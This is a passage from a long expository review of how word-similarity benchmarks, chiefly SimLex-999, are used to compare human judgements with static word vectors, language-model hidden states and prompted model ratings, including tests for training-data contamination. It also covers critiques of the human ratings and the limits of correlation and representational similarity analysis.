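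There are other reasons to expect a model's answers to beat its own cosines. A model that sees both words of a pair can work out the intended sense of each, which isn't possible when each word's vector is computed in advance. The model can also use information that the cosine obscures. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's hidden states how two words are related. In every model they tried, opposites were the easiest relation to detect and synonyms the hardest. So the hidden states for "hot" and "cold" can be close together by cosine and still contain clear information that the words are opposites. A probe learns which directions in the space carry that information, whereas the cosine combines them with all the others in a single score.

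Prompted models do not outperform static vectors on every task. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared static vectors, older models such as BERT, and three prompted large language models on five tasks built from human word associations. The prompted models were better at producing the word that people associate with a cue, while static vectors were better at picking which two of three words belong together. Song and colleagues suggest that the retrieval tasks depend more on similarity and the pairing tasks more on relatedness, which static vectors have long captured well.

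### Has the model already seen the ratings?

SimLex-999 has been free to download since 2014, with the average human rating beside each word pair. Language models train on text from the web, and the companies that build the best ones do not publish a list of their training data, so a model could reproduce some ratings from memory. Static vectors do not have this problem, because a program that counts neighbouring words cannot learn anything useful from a table of ratings.

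If GPT-4 would have scored 0.78 unaided, as a typical human rater does, a rough calculation suggests that it would have to remember the ratings of about 36% of the pairs to reach 0.86. The amount by which Spearman's ρ falls short of 1 is proportional to the sum of the squared rank differences, and a pair whose rating the model remembers adds almost nothing to that sum. Remembering 36% of the pairs would therefore cut the shortfall by about 36%, from 0.22 to 0.14. Remembering only 5% would raise the score by about 0.01.

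GPT-4's mistakes are evidence against memorisation on that scale. The list gives opposites very low ratings, and a model that had memorised it would not overrate groom–bride and south–north, as GPT-4 does. The Dutch results are further evidence. The Dutch ratings were new, but the English ratings of the same pairs had been public for years, and the two sets correlate at 0.73. A model that had memorised the English ratings perfectly and gave them for the Dutch translations would therefore score 0.73, whereas GPT-4 scored 0.761. A mixture of memory and judgement could also produce that score, so the comparison rules out only pure recitation.

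dos Santos and Leal looked for memorisation directly, with three tests on seven models and several dozen datasets:

- They gave the model a dataset's name and date and asked for some of its word pairs.
- They gave it some pairs from a dataset and asked for others.
- They gave it pairs to rate and counted how often its rating was exactly the published one.

The models could name pairs from a few famous sets, including RG-65, WordSim-353 and MEN. They mostly failed to continue a list from a sample, although Claude 3 Opus did better than the rest. Exact matches were the rarest. Dos Santos and Leal conclude that the models know very little about these datasets. However, SimLex-999, the set researchers use most, was among the four with the most exact matches, which is a mild reason for caution.

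The third test also misses much partial memorization. SimLex-999 ratings have two decimal places, so a model that has memorized only that "clothes" and "closet" scored low, and answers 2, will not match the actual rating of 1.96. That partial memory would still improve its ranking of the word pairs. The highest-scoring prompt in dos Santos and Leal's table was adapted from the SimLex-999 instructions, so it is also the prompt most likely to trigger recall of the dataset, if the model was trained on it. Clear instructions probably explain most of the gain, since the WordSim-353 wording did nearly as well on the similarity sets.

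Trott included a dataset that appeared after GPT-4's training, a set of ratings of iconicity, or how much a word sounds like what it means. GPT-4's answers correlated with these ratings at 0.59, at least as high as the agreement between one person and the rest. They also matched an older, independent set of iconicity ratings more closely than the new human ratings did. GPT-4 can therefore produce human-like ratings without having seen the new ones. But iconicity is a different property from similarity, so it remains unclear how much memory adds on SimLex-999.

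New similarity ratings are a closer test, and *PAP900* (dos Santos, Leal and colleagues, 2025) provides them for 900 pairs of Portuguese adjectives for emotions, such as *contente* and *triste* (happy and sad). At least 30 psychology students at the University of Porto rated each pair. Most students rated the same pairs twice, about a month apart, once for similarity and once for relatedness. The correlation between one student's ratings and the average of the others' was 0.757 for similarity and 0.675 for relatedness. The pairs rated low on similarity but higher on relatedness were mostly opposites, the kind of pair on which embeddings do worst.

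*Can a Large Language Model Replace Humans at Rating Lexical Semantic Relations* (*Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) included PAP900 for this reason. It tested models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic on English and Portuguese datasets. It concludes that the models' ratings correlate strongly with human ratings and that models could supplement or even replace crowdsourced raters.

PAP900 is a clean test only for models whose training text ends before its ratings were first released, because later models might have learned them. The ratings have been public since at least 4 November 2024, the date of the second version of *PAP900* (2024) on Mendeley Data. A lower score on PAP900 than on SimLex-999 would also be hard to interpret, because the sets differ in language and subject as well as in age. Models had already done worse on similarity in Portuguese than in English when all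 the datasets were old. Comparing older and newer models on PAP900 itself would be more informative. If the newer ones improved much more there than on a set that no model has seen, exposure to the ratings would be the likely reason.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a 2025 study, models and people gave nearly identical ratings to a published set of moral scenarios, but the correlation became considerably weaker when the researchers reworded the scenarios. The models may have seen the originals in training or, as the paper argues, they may respond to changes of wording differently from people. Pairs of single words like those in SimLex-999 can't be reworded, but researchers can write new pairs. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends new material as the best protection against test items appearing in the training data,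 and advises researchers who reuse old material to search the training data or run tests for contamination.

### Do the answers match the hidden states?

If a model's answers depended only on the distances between its vectors, the answers and the distances would rank word pairs the same way. Schiekiera and colleagues tested how closely the two agree in eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. They gave the models two tasks from psychology, rather than asking for ratings, and compared the results with the models' hidden states.

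In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue such as "dog" with 16 other nouns and had to pick the two most semantically related to it. Over 313 such trials, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared with "dog" exactly once. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and wrote five associated words, repeating this 126 times.

Each task produces a table in which each row records the words the model chose or wrote for one cue. Schiekiera and colleagues reduced the weight of words that came up for many cues, then computed the cosine between every two rows. Two cues count as similar if they drew similar responses, so "dog" and "cat" can be similar without eliciting each other, as long as both elicit words like "pet" and "fur".

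They then used representational similarity analysis on 500,000 noun pairs to compare these similarities with the cosines between the hidden states. Their baselines were two older kinds of vector and a "consensus", the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
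| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

The hidden states match forced choices much better than free associations, which match the hidden states no better than FastText, a set of vectors unrelated to the model, does. These results are averages over all layers and four ways of extracting the hidden states. The match with forced choices peaks about 30% of the way through the network, or 72% when the hidden states are averaged over many sentences.

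The forced-choice prompt asked for the most "semantically related" words, so "leash" was as good an answer for "dog" as "wolf". The experiment therefore does not show that hidden states encode similarity rather than association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the form of the data. In the forced-choice task, every cue draws on the same 5,000 words, so any two cues have plenty of data to compare. In free association, the model can write anything, so two cues often share no responses and their similarity is at or near zero.

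Their analysis of nearest neighbours supports this explanation. For each noun, they counted how many of its five closest nouns by hidden state were also among its five closest by behaviour. The overlap was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association. When they compared the 200 closest nouns instead, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29%, while free association did best at five. Free association therefore carries nearly as much information about a word's closest neighbours, but much less about the rest of the vocabulary. Most randomly chosen pairs of nouns are only weakly related, so the correlation over 500,000 pairs depends heavily on such pairs. The pairs in SimLex-999 are mostly associated, and for these the difference between the two tasks might be much smaller.

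Even the forced choices agree only moderately with the hidden states. A model's hidden-state similarities agree better with another model's than with its own answers. Part of the reason must be noise. Each noun appears only once with each cue, and whether the model picks it depends on the other 15 on the list. The model might pick "puppy" and "kennel" over "wolf" in one trial and readily pick "wolf" in another. The consensus, by contrast, averages over seven models and all their layers. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities for nouns that the regression had not seen, FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 57% of the variance. Adding the two behavioural measures raised this to 59%.

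These eight models are small, the vocabulary contains only nouns, and choosing from a list is not the same as rating a pair from 0 to 6. Still, a correlation of 0.43 is low enough that a model's cosines and its answers are poor substitutes for each other. For closed models such as GPT-4, researchers have only the answers, so a score of 0.86 shows how the model responds to questions about similarity but leaves the arrangement of its vectors largely unknown.

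## Are the SimLex-999 ratings a sound standard of similarity?

Every score in the preceding sections measures agreement with the average human rating, which is treated as correct. A model therefore loses points for placing smart and dumb close together, whether or not the raters had good reason to rate them as dissimilar. Critics have questioned what the ratings measure, whose judgements they record, and whether matching them matters much.

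### The trouble with opposites

Milajevs and Griffiths (2016), in *A Proposal for Linguistic Similarity Datasets Based on Commonality Lists*, noticed that smart–dumb and trick–size have similar scores, which they give as 0.55 and 0.48 (Hill and colleagues' paper has 0.60 for smart–dumb). Yet smart and dumb both describe intelligence and name opposite ends of the scale, while a trick and a size are different sorts of thing. A low rating can therefore mean either that two words contrast or that there is nothing to compare, and the two cases can't be told apart from the rating alone.

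Markman and Gentner (1993) proposed in *Splitting the Differences* that people compare two things by lining up their structures. A difference is "alignable" if it relates to the structure they share. The difference between smart and dumb is alignable because both words give a position on the same scale. Trick and size share little structure, so most of their differences are nonalignable.

The low score for smart–dumb has a good defence, though, which is easiest to see in the contrast model of the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each thing as a set of features and computes the similarity of $a$ and $b$ as

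$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

$A\cap B$ contains the features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent the features are, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

Suppose that smart and dumb share three features (they describe people, concern the mind and come in degrees) and that each has one feature of its own (high for smart, low for dumb). If every feature counts as 1, $\theta$ is 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5, their similarity is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. If trick and size have four features each and share none, their similarity is 0 − 2 − 2 = −4. Smart and dumb are therefore more similar than trick and size, which agrees with Milajevs and Griffiths. But the prominence of a feature depends on the task. If a question makes high and low count as 7 each, the similarity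 of smart and dumb drops to 3 − 3.5 − 3.5 = −4, the same as for trick and size.

The SimLex-999 instructions explain similarity through synonyms. When someone is deciding whether smart and dumb are synonyms, the one feature that separates them outweighs everything they share, so the pair's low rating is correct under these instructions. Whether the ratings suit a program depends on its purpose. A program that judges whether a review is favourable has to keep good and bad apart, but one that sorts adjectives into classes should put small and big together.

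Kliegr and Zamazal's data page, *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, offers Czech ratings of the SimLex-999 pairs under three sets of guidelines: the original ones, those of WordSim-353, and new ones based on whether two words are interchangeable. Because the pairs are the same each time, the ratings can be used to measure how much the ranking depends on the question. But interchangeability is ambiguous for opposites, because it can mean that two words fit the same sentence or that swapping them preserves its meaning. Schulte im Walde (2020) points out that love and hate occur in identical contexts, as in "the boy loves the cat" and "the boy hates the cat". Swapping the verbs leaves a good sentence but reverses its meaning.

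SimLex-999's convention of rating opposites as dissimilar has a large effect on models' scores. The pattern-based vectors of Schwartz and colleagues gained 0.083 on SimLex-999 from pushing opposites apart. That gain comes from matching the convention, and it is bigger than many reported improvements.

Milajevs and Griffiths propose replacing the numerical ratings with lists, written by people, of what two things have in common and how they differ. In earlier experiments, the number of commonalities that people listed rose with their similarity ratings. A pair with nothing to compare would get an empty list, so trick–size would look quite different from smart–dumb. Collecting such lists takes much more work than collecting slider positions, and they suggest a game that rewards players for contributing them. Their paper describes the plan but doesn't collect the data.

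### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity is a usable idea, calling it "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) set out his argument in *Respects for Similarity*. Just as one has to say what something moves in relation to, one has to say in what respects two things are similar. A listener learns little from "John is similar to Bill" until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players. Any two things share endless properties. A cup and a closet, for instance, both weigh less than an elephant. On Goodman's view, the word "similar" adds nothing to the choice of which properties count.

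Experiments confirm that context can change how similar two things seem. People judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets than when no context was given. Milajevs and Griffiths quote another experiment by Medin and colleagues, in which people rated black and white at 2.2 when they saw only those two, but at 4.0 when they compared black with white and red together. The rating for black and red rose less, from 4.2 to 4.9. Black and white are at opposite ends of the greyscale, but both are colourless, unlike red.

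SimLex-999 does not control this kind of context. Its raters saw about seven pairs on a screen, and when they rated one pair, the others may have drawn their attention to some properties over others. The effect is probably weaker than in the experiment with black and white, where people compared one colour directly with two others.

Medin and colleagues take Goodman's criticism seriously but do not give up on similarity. They argue that the process of comparing two things determines which respects matter, in systematic ways that psychologists can study. They also note that people agree fairly well when they rate similarity, which would be odd if the notion were hopelessly ambiguous. A sceptic could answer that researchers and participants share unstated assumptions about what counts. That would be a serious problem for a theory that used similarity to explain how people form concepts, but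 it is a smaller one for SimLex-999, which is meant to record the judgements that English speakers tend to make.

One of Tversky's experiments is better evidence that such judgements have a stable basis. A group of 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs among 12 vehicles, such as bus, sled and elevator. A separate group of 40 people, who made no comparisons, had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. Pairs tended to be rated more similar when more features had been listed for both vehicles (a correlation of 0.68), and less similar when more had been listed for only one of them (−0.36).

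However, the vehicles all belonged to one category. Psychologists usually use a single category in such studies so that the items have something in common to compare. SimLex-999 puts cup–mug, win–dominate and smart–dumb on one scale, and a model's score depends on whether it orders such unlike pairs correctly. Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, argue that people find it more natural to start from one word, such as cup, and rank several others by closeness to it. They concede that collecting good candidates for every starting word is hard.

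Tversky found that similarity judgments can also depend on the order of comparison. Of 69 people asked which statement they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. In another test, two groups of 77 people rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, but saw the names in opposite orders. The average rating was reliably higher when the less prominent country came first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

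Tversky's own theory suggests that asymmetry is a limited problem for the SimLex-999 ratings. Asymmetry arises when a question has a direction, as in "how similar is $a$ to $b$?", because people then concentrate on the features of $a$, which makes $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. When the question is how similar two things are to each other, the weights should be equal and the order should not matter. Synonymy has no direction, so the SimLex-999 raters probably gave roughly symmetrical answers. Tversky's results are a stronger objection to treating cosines as a theory of how people compare things.

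### Association in the human ratings

Hill and colleagues wanted ratings of similarity without association, but people asked about similarity often answer with thematic links. Simmons and Estes (2008), in *Individual differences in the perception of similarity and difference*, showed 35 students 30 words, each with two alternatives, and asked which alternative was more similar to the word. For pencil, the choices were pen and eraser. Forty-six percent of the students consistently chose thematic partners like eraser, 31% consistently chose partners of the same kind, like pen, and the rest showed no clear preference. When the question used "like" instead of "similar to", the thematic group grew to 57%.

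In a later experiment, 35 students rated single pairs from 1 to 7, as the SimLex-999 raters did on their own scale. Simmons and Estes had matched the thematic partners (such as torture for dungeon) and the same-kind partners (basement) for strength of association and for how often the words occur together. Even so, 23% of the students consistently rated the thematic pairs higher, while 40% consistently rated the same-kind pairs higher. Matching association strength therefore does not remove the influence of a shared scene, and the partial correlation described earlier, which holds association constant, would leave some of it in place.

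Students seem to give high thematic ratings partly because of their beliefs about similarity and partly out of haste. Those who agreed more strongly that things are similar if they occur in the same scenario tended to give higher thematic ratings, as did those who reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking. The two factors were unrelated and together explained 22% of the variance in how often students preferred the thematic pair.

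*Similarity is as similarity does* (2019), a later reply in *Cognition*, reports three experiments with a modified task. People gave thematic answers much less often than in earlier work, and preferred them only when asked which item "goes with" another. The paper concludes that association intrudes on similarity judgements but is not part of similarity. If so, clear instructions should reduce the intrusion, as Simmons and Estes found in another of their studies, where people told to use features alone could largely discount thematic links.

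The SimLex-999 raters had clearer instructions than most of these students, with examples of related but dissimilar pairs. Ratings from the Dutch version, which uses a translation of the same instructions, suggest that the instructions work. In *SimLex-999 for Dutch* (Brans and Bloem, 2024), Dutch speakers gave the related pair heart–surgery 1.80 out of 10, only slightly above the 1.61 they gave the unrelated pair bath–wife.

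Association probably still influences the ratings somewhat. In the English ratings, clothes–closet scores well above dirty–narrow, although a closet is not a kind of clothing, just as dirty is not a kind of narrow. Part–whole pairs also average more than twice as high as opposites, though not all of that difference comes from association, because parts can resemble their wholes. A model unaffected by association might therefore score slightly below one affected about as much as the average rater.

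### One average, several kinds of rater

Earlier studies had found that thematic links raise similarity ratings a little on average, and researchers had assumed that these links affect everyone a little. Simmons and Estes conclude from their groups that the small average combines people who gave thematic links great weight with people who gave them almost none.

If a third of the raters set the slider at 5 for some pair and the others set it at 1, the average is 2.3, which becomes a published score of 3.9 out of 10 although nobody chose that position. A second sample from the same population would give nearly the same average. The noise ceiling of about 0.99 calculated earlier is therefore consistent with raters who disagree systematically, because it measures how repeatable the average is, not how many people share it.

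Brans and Bloem report that in the Dutch data, the reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.26 to 0.59 across groups of raters, while the reliability of the averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.96. They publish a standard deviation with each average, which makes disputed pairs easy to find but does not show whether the raters split into two opposed camps or held a wide spread of opinions.

Hill and colleagues also filtered the English raters for agreement, so anyone who consistently gave thematic links high ratings was likely to be removed. The published scores therefore reflect the majority's idea of similarity more clearly, but show less of how Americans vary. The remaining raters have an average pairwise correlation of 0.67, so they must agree on most of the ranking. Anyone with the individual ratings could group the raters by how they score pairs like clothes and closet, then compare a model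 with each group separately.

### Words without sentences

The raters saw each pair of words without a sentence to show which meaning was intended. Faruqui and colleagues give the example of bank and money, which score 8.5 out of 10 in WordSim-353. That score makes sense only if bank means the financial institution, and a vector that also reflects river banks is marked down for it. Wang and colleagues note that, in the same set, stock and oil score 6.34 while stock and egg score 1.81, apparently because the raters were thinking of the stock market, not a supermarket's stock.

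Hill and colleagues argued that when people rate a pair of words, the second word usually makes clear which sense of the first is meant. A cosine compares vectors computed separately for each word, so it lacks this context, which accounts for some of the gap between cosines and prompted models.

Sometimes the second word in a pair does not make clear which sense is meant. English has both *movie* and *film*, but Dutch has only *film*, so the Dutch list pairs it with *filmrol*, which can mean a reel of film or a part in a film. The raters gave the pair 3.92, while the Dutch model BERTje gave it a cosine of 0.80, one of its largest errors.

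Raters could instead see the words in sentences, as in the Stanford contextual word similarity dataset of Huang and colleagues. In that dataset, *bank* in "the east bank of the river" should score low against *money* in a sentence about money laundering. This suits language models better, but the choice of sentences also influences the ratings.

### Ratings in other languages

Hill and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States, but researchers have since translated the pairs into many languages and collected new ratings, which shows how far the judgements depend on who makes them. Brans and Bloem collected ratings from 235 native speakers of Dutch and compared three versions:

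| Versions | Raters per pair | Correlation between the average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English and German | about 50 and 13 | 0.75 |
| English and Dutch | about 50 and 10 to 19 | 0.75 |
| German and Dutch | 13 and 10 to 19 | 0.68 |

Brans and Bloem were surprised that German and Dutch agree least, since the two languages are closely related. Noise explains part of this, because both versions had few raters. If the German and Dutch average ratings each have a reliability of about 0.9, correcting for noise raises the three correlations to roughly 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. This cuts the gap between them by about half, but all three remain well below 1.

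Translation accounts for some of the remaining difference between the English and Dutch ratings, because the Dutch raters sometimes judged pairs with different meanings. The yard is not in common use in Dutch, and translating *meter–yard* as *meter–meter* would have been pointless, so the Dutch list has *meter–decimeter*. *Dumb–dense* became *dom–onderontwikkeld*, and *onderontwikkeld* means "underdeveloped".

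Languages also divide up meanings differently. *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (Rubehn and List, 2025) reports that in Multi-SimLex, Spanish speakers rated "bank" and "seat" as far more similar than speakers of the other languages did, because *banco* means both a bank and a bench. To limit the effect of such cases, Rubehn and List average the ratings over all the languages.

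Similarity ratings seem to change much less with a new pool of English raters than with a new language, judging by the correlation of 0.91 between the original verb ratings and those later collected by Gerz and colleagues. The ratings are a reasonable standard for English, but models of other languages need ratings by speakers of those languages. Some versions, including ones for Spanish, Croatian and Slovenian, provide translated pairs without new ratings. If English and Slovenian agree about as well as English and Dutch do, a model that reproduced Slovenian speakers' judgements perfectly would score only about 0.75 against the English ratings.

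### Does a good score predict anything else?

People who choose word vectors for an application want a quick way to tell which ones will work. Faruqui and colleagues cite two studies from 2015 that found no strong correlation between scores on word-similarity sets and performance on tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis. In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues took 19 sets of static vectors, made a second version of each by removing its most dominant directions, and tested all of them on ten sentence classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions by type and detecting paraphrases. They then correlated the vectors' scores on each similarity set with their scores on each task.

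| Test of the vectors | Average correlation over ten tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| MEN | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Stanford's set of rare words | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| EvalRank | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues describe the link between similarity scores and task performance as weak, but it looks stronger than that in their results. The correlations for SimLex-999 are all positive and reach 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. MTurk-771, which measures relatedness, does slightly better than SimLex-999, so for these tasks, separating similarity from relatedness did not produce a more useful test. The differences between the two word lists are uncertain, because with 38 sets of vectors, half of them variants of the other half, the true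 value behind a measured correlation of 0.43 could easily be 0.15 or 0.65.

The last row is EvalRank, the test that Wang and colleagues propose instead. It takes the quarter of the pairs that people rated highest in each of 13 similarity sets and mixes each word's partner with about 22,000 other words. The score depends on how high the partner ranks when all of those words are sorted by cosine similarity to the original word. Wang and colleagues argue that applications need very similar words to be close together and other words to be far enough away, while the order of the dissimilar pairs hardly matters. Spearman's ρ on SimLex-999 gives that order as much weight as any other part of the ranking.

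Whitening, a transformation that spreads vectors evenly in all directions, raised the agreement of BERT's sentence vectors with human similarity ratings from 47 to 72 (out of 100), but lowered their accuracy on one sentiment task from 85% to 80%. Corrections to cosine similarity, such as those for outsized dimensions, may therefore improve a similarity score without making the vectors more useful.

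Results from two Dutch models are another reason for caution. On the Dutch SimLex-999, BERTje scored 0.42 and RobBERT 0.25, although RobBERT had outperformed BERTje in an earlier study of emotion detection. Much of RobBERT's deficit came from words that its tokenizer splits into pieces, and it scored 0.46 on the pairs without such words.

All of this evidence comes from static vectors and models of BERT's generation. It would be rash to extend it to current large language models, since most uses of them don't involve comparing word vectors. Text-embedding models are used more like the older models, since search engines rank texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A direct test would score a few dozen recent models on SimLex-999 with one fixed method and correlate those scores with the models' results on search and classification.

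### Where the objections matter

Every published SimLex-999 score reflects the dataset's treatment of opposites and its averaging over raters, and no choice of model or extraction method removes these effects. Thematic association also still influences every score, though its effect seems to be small. Researchers can describe their results accurately as agreement with a filtered group of Americans about how close two words come to being synonyms.

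Context, language and usefulness matter only for certain claims. The missing context makes it unfair to compare a cosine with a prompted model, but it affects two sets of static vectors about equally. Differences between languages don't prevent ranking models of English, but they undermine any claim that a model agrees with people in general. A weak link between SimLex-999 scores and performance on other tasks matters to someone choosing vectors for a product. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model orders word pairs as people do, provided they don't call the higher-scoring model better.

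## What can a correlation show about concepts shared by people and models?

The definition-derived vectors of Xu and colleagues match the average SimLex-999 rating about as well as a typical rater does. Partly on the strength of such results, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* concludes that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text alone. To get from the correlation to that conclusion, one has to accept several further claims:

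- The model would also agree with people about pairs outside the list.
- Agreement about the order of the pairs means that the two systems organise concepts in nearly the same way.
- They do so because they rely on the same features of things.
- Concepts that stand in the same relations to one another have the same meaning.

Any of these can be false when the correlation is high.

### How much 999 pairs cover

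SimLex-999 has human similarity ratings for 999 of the 527,878 possible pairs of its 1,028 words, or 0.19%. On average, each word appears in about two rated pairs.

Hill and colleagues took 900 of their 999 pairs from association norms, but nearly all of the 527,878 possible pairs are unassociated. If they had picked the 999 at random, a score of 0.776 would estimate the agreement over the full set to within about 0.03. As it is, the score over the full set could be higher, because embeddings are good at telling related words from unrelated ones, or lower, because most pairs would have human ratings near 0 and the order among those would be mostly noise. Finding out with 50 raters per pair would take about 26 million ratings, some 440 times as many as Hill and colleagues collected.

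The list also leaves large gaps in the structure. Linking all 1,028 words into one network would take at least 1,027 rated pairs, and the list has only 999, so the words must fall into at least 29 groups with no rated pair between them. Rotating all the vectors of one group together would change their cosines with words outside the group but not with each other, so the model's score would stay the same. Real models are unlikely to be wrong in exactly this way, but SimLex-999 could not detect such an error.

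### How loosely a correlation ties two rankings together

Spearman's ρ depends only on rank order, so a model can score 1 without reproducing a sharp boundary that people draw between near-synonyms and other word pairs.

This would matter less if the ratings covered every pair of words. In the 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard showed that the order of all the distances among a set of points usually determines their arrangement almost completely, if there are enough points and few dimensions. SimLex-999 gives the order of only 999 of the distances between its words.

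A correlation of 0.776 also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Two models can each score 0.776 against the human ratings and correlate with each other at only 0.20. To see why, write each ranking as a list of 999 ranks and subtract the average rank from every entry. Spearman's ρ between two rankings is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine of 0.776 corresponds to an angle of 39.1°. If one model lies 39.1° from the human ranking in one direction and another lies 39.1° from it in the opposite direction, the two models are 78.2° apart, and the cosine of 78.2° is 0.20. They cannot be further apart than that, because the direct route between them is never longer than the route through the human ranking. In general, two models that both score $\rho = \cos\theta$ must correlate with each other at no less than

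$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1 = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

If the two models' errors are unrelated, they should correlate at about $\rho^2$.

| Score of each model against people | Lowest possible correlation between the models | Correlation if their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.414 (word2vec) | −0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.692 (the best text-embedding model in Ranjan's test) | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 0.776 (definition-derived vectors) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
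| 0.86 (GPT-4's written ratings) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 (the noise ceiling) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Two models can be completely uncorrelated with each other if each correlates with the human ratings at less than about 0.71. All static vectors trained only on plain text score in that range.

Real models are far above the minimum because they tend to make the same mistakes, such as overrating the similarity of opposites. For instance, the models that Schiekiera and colleagues tested had much the same hidden-state similarities as one another. Agreement among many models is therefore weak evidence that all of them are right about human concepts. They learned from much the same text and may share its biases.

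### Comparing whole tables

In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way to compare mental representations with what they represent. They argued that the pattern of relations among things should carry over to their representations, so that similar things have similar representations, and they called this a second-order isomorphism. The mental image of a square need not itself be square. In their experiment, people judged how alike the shapes of 15 American states were, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgements had much the same structure.

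Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. The systems can work in entirely different ways. One may be a model that represents each word with 8,192 numbers, and the other may be a group of people rating similarity with sliders. A SimLex-999 score is the same calculation using only 0.19% of the possible pairs of its words.

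The method also has roots in a philosophical dispute, which *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts. Paul Churchland proposed that a brain represents a thing as a position in the space of its possible patterns of activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so on this view no two people would ever share a concept. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing where concepts lie relative to one another within each system. They found that neural networks with different inputs and numbers of units arranged the same items in similar ways. Churchland considered this a decisive reply, but Fodor and Lepore did not.

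### When different features give the same table

One system could compare animals only by whether they fly, and another only by anatomy. Both would place robins close to sparrows and far from mice, so their similarity scores for these animals would be similar. Their scores for bats would differ, but a test without bats would not reveal this.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of one image classifier to sort photographs into ten categories. They trained one copy on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. The second copy learned to use only that pixel, so it sorted perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance without it.

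Next, the researchers chose the pixel positions so that categories close together for the first network also had pixels close together. The RSA score between the two networks then rose almost to the level found between two ordinary networks. When the positions had no such relation to the first network's distances, the score was much lower. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, and the dependence of the score on the choice of test items a modulation effect.

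Networks that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture also matched the activity in a macaque's visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did. In the last experiment the researchers positioned the pixels by the hierarchy of the categories, without fitting the positions to any brain data. They put the pixels for living things near one another and the pixels for faces closer still. A network that relied on these pixels matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did.

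Dujmović and colleagues planted all of these shortcuts themselves and acknowledge that their results cannot show whether similar ones explain any published finding. But their experiment with the hierarchy is worrying for tests of concepts, because most sets of words or objects also fall into a hierarchy. Any feature that follows the hierarchy will produce roughly the right table, and words have many such features, including the category names in their definitions. So even if the model and the participants both tend to pair two animals in the odd-one-out test, they may have relied on different facts about animals.

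Philosophers have drawn a similar conclusion. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures of similarity match up different mechanisms in a network and a brain, and that RSA does not determine which of them matters for recognising objects.

### When the same information gives different tables

The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four detectors on a ring, 90° apart, each responding to directions less than 90° from its own. If the detectors point exactly north, east, south and west, a signal from the north and a signal from the east each activate a single, different detector, so their similarity is 0. If the whole set is turned by 45°, each signal activates two detectors equally,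 one of which they share, and their similarity rises to 0.5.

A simple readout recovers the direction perfectly from either arrangement, so both contain the same information, but their similarity tables differ. A model's similarity table could therefore differ from people's while its vectors still support the same judgements, if whatever reads those vectors compensates for the difference. This is a reason not to treat a low cosine-based score as proof that a model lacks the relevant concept. Diera and Scherp's probes give another reason, since they easily picked out opposites from hidden states.

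Training can also distort the similarity tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many small networks, each trained to report two features of its input. Networks with the same two tasks should have had the most similar tables, followed by networks that shared one task. Biases in how networks represent easier and harder features substantially distorted that pattern.

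### Does the structure hold across tasks?

One way to get beyond a single table is to measure the same concepts in several ways. If a person has a stable concept of a lizard, it should show up whether the person lists its features, compares it with a snake or rates how similar the two are. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

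- Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch, and four raters had then checked every feature against every item.
- Eighteen Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, 200 times each.
- Ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

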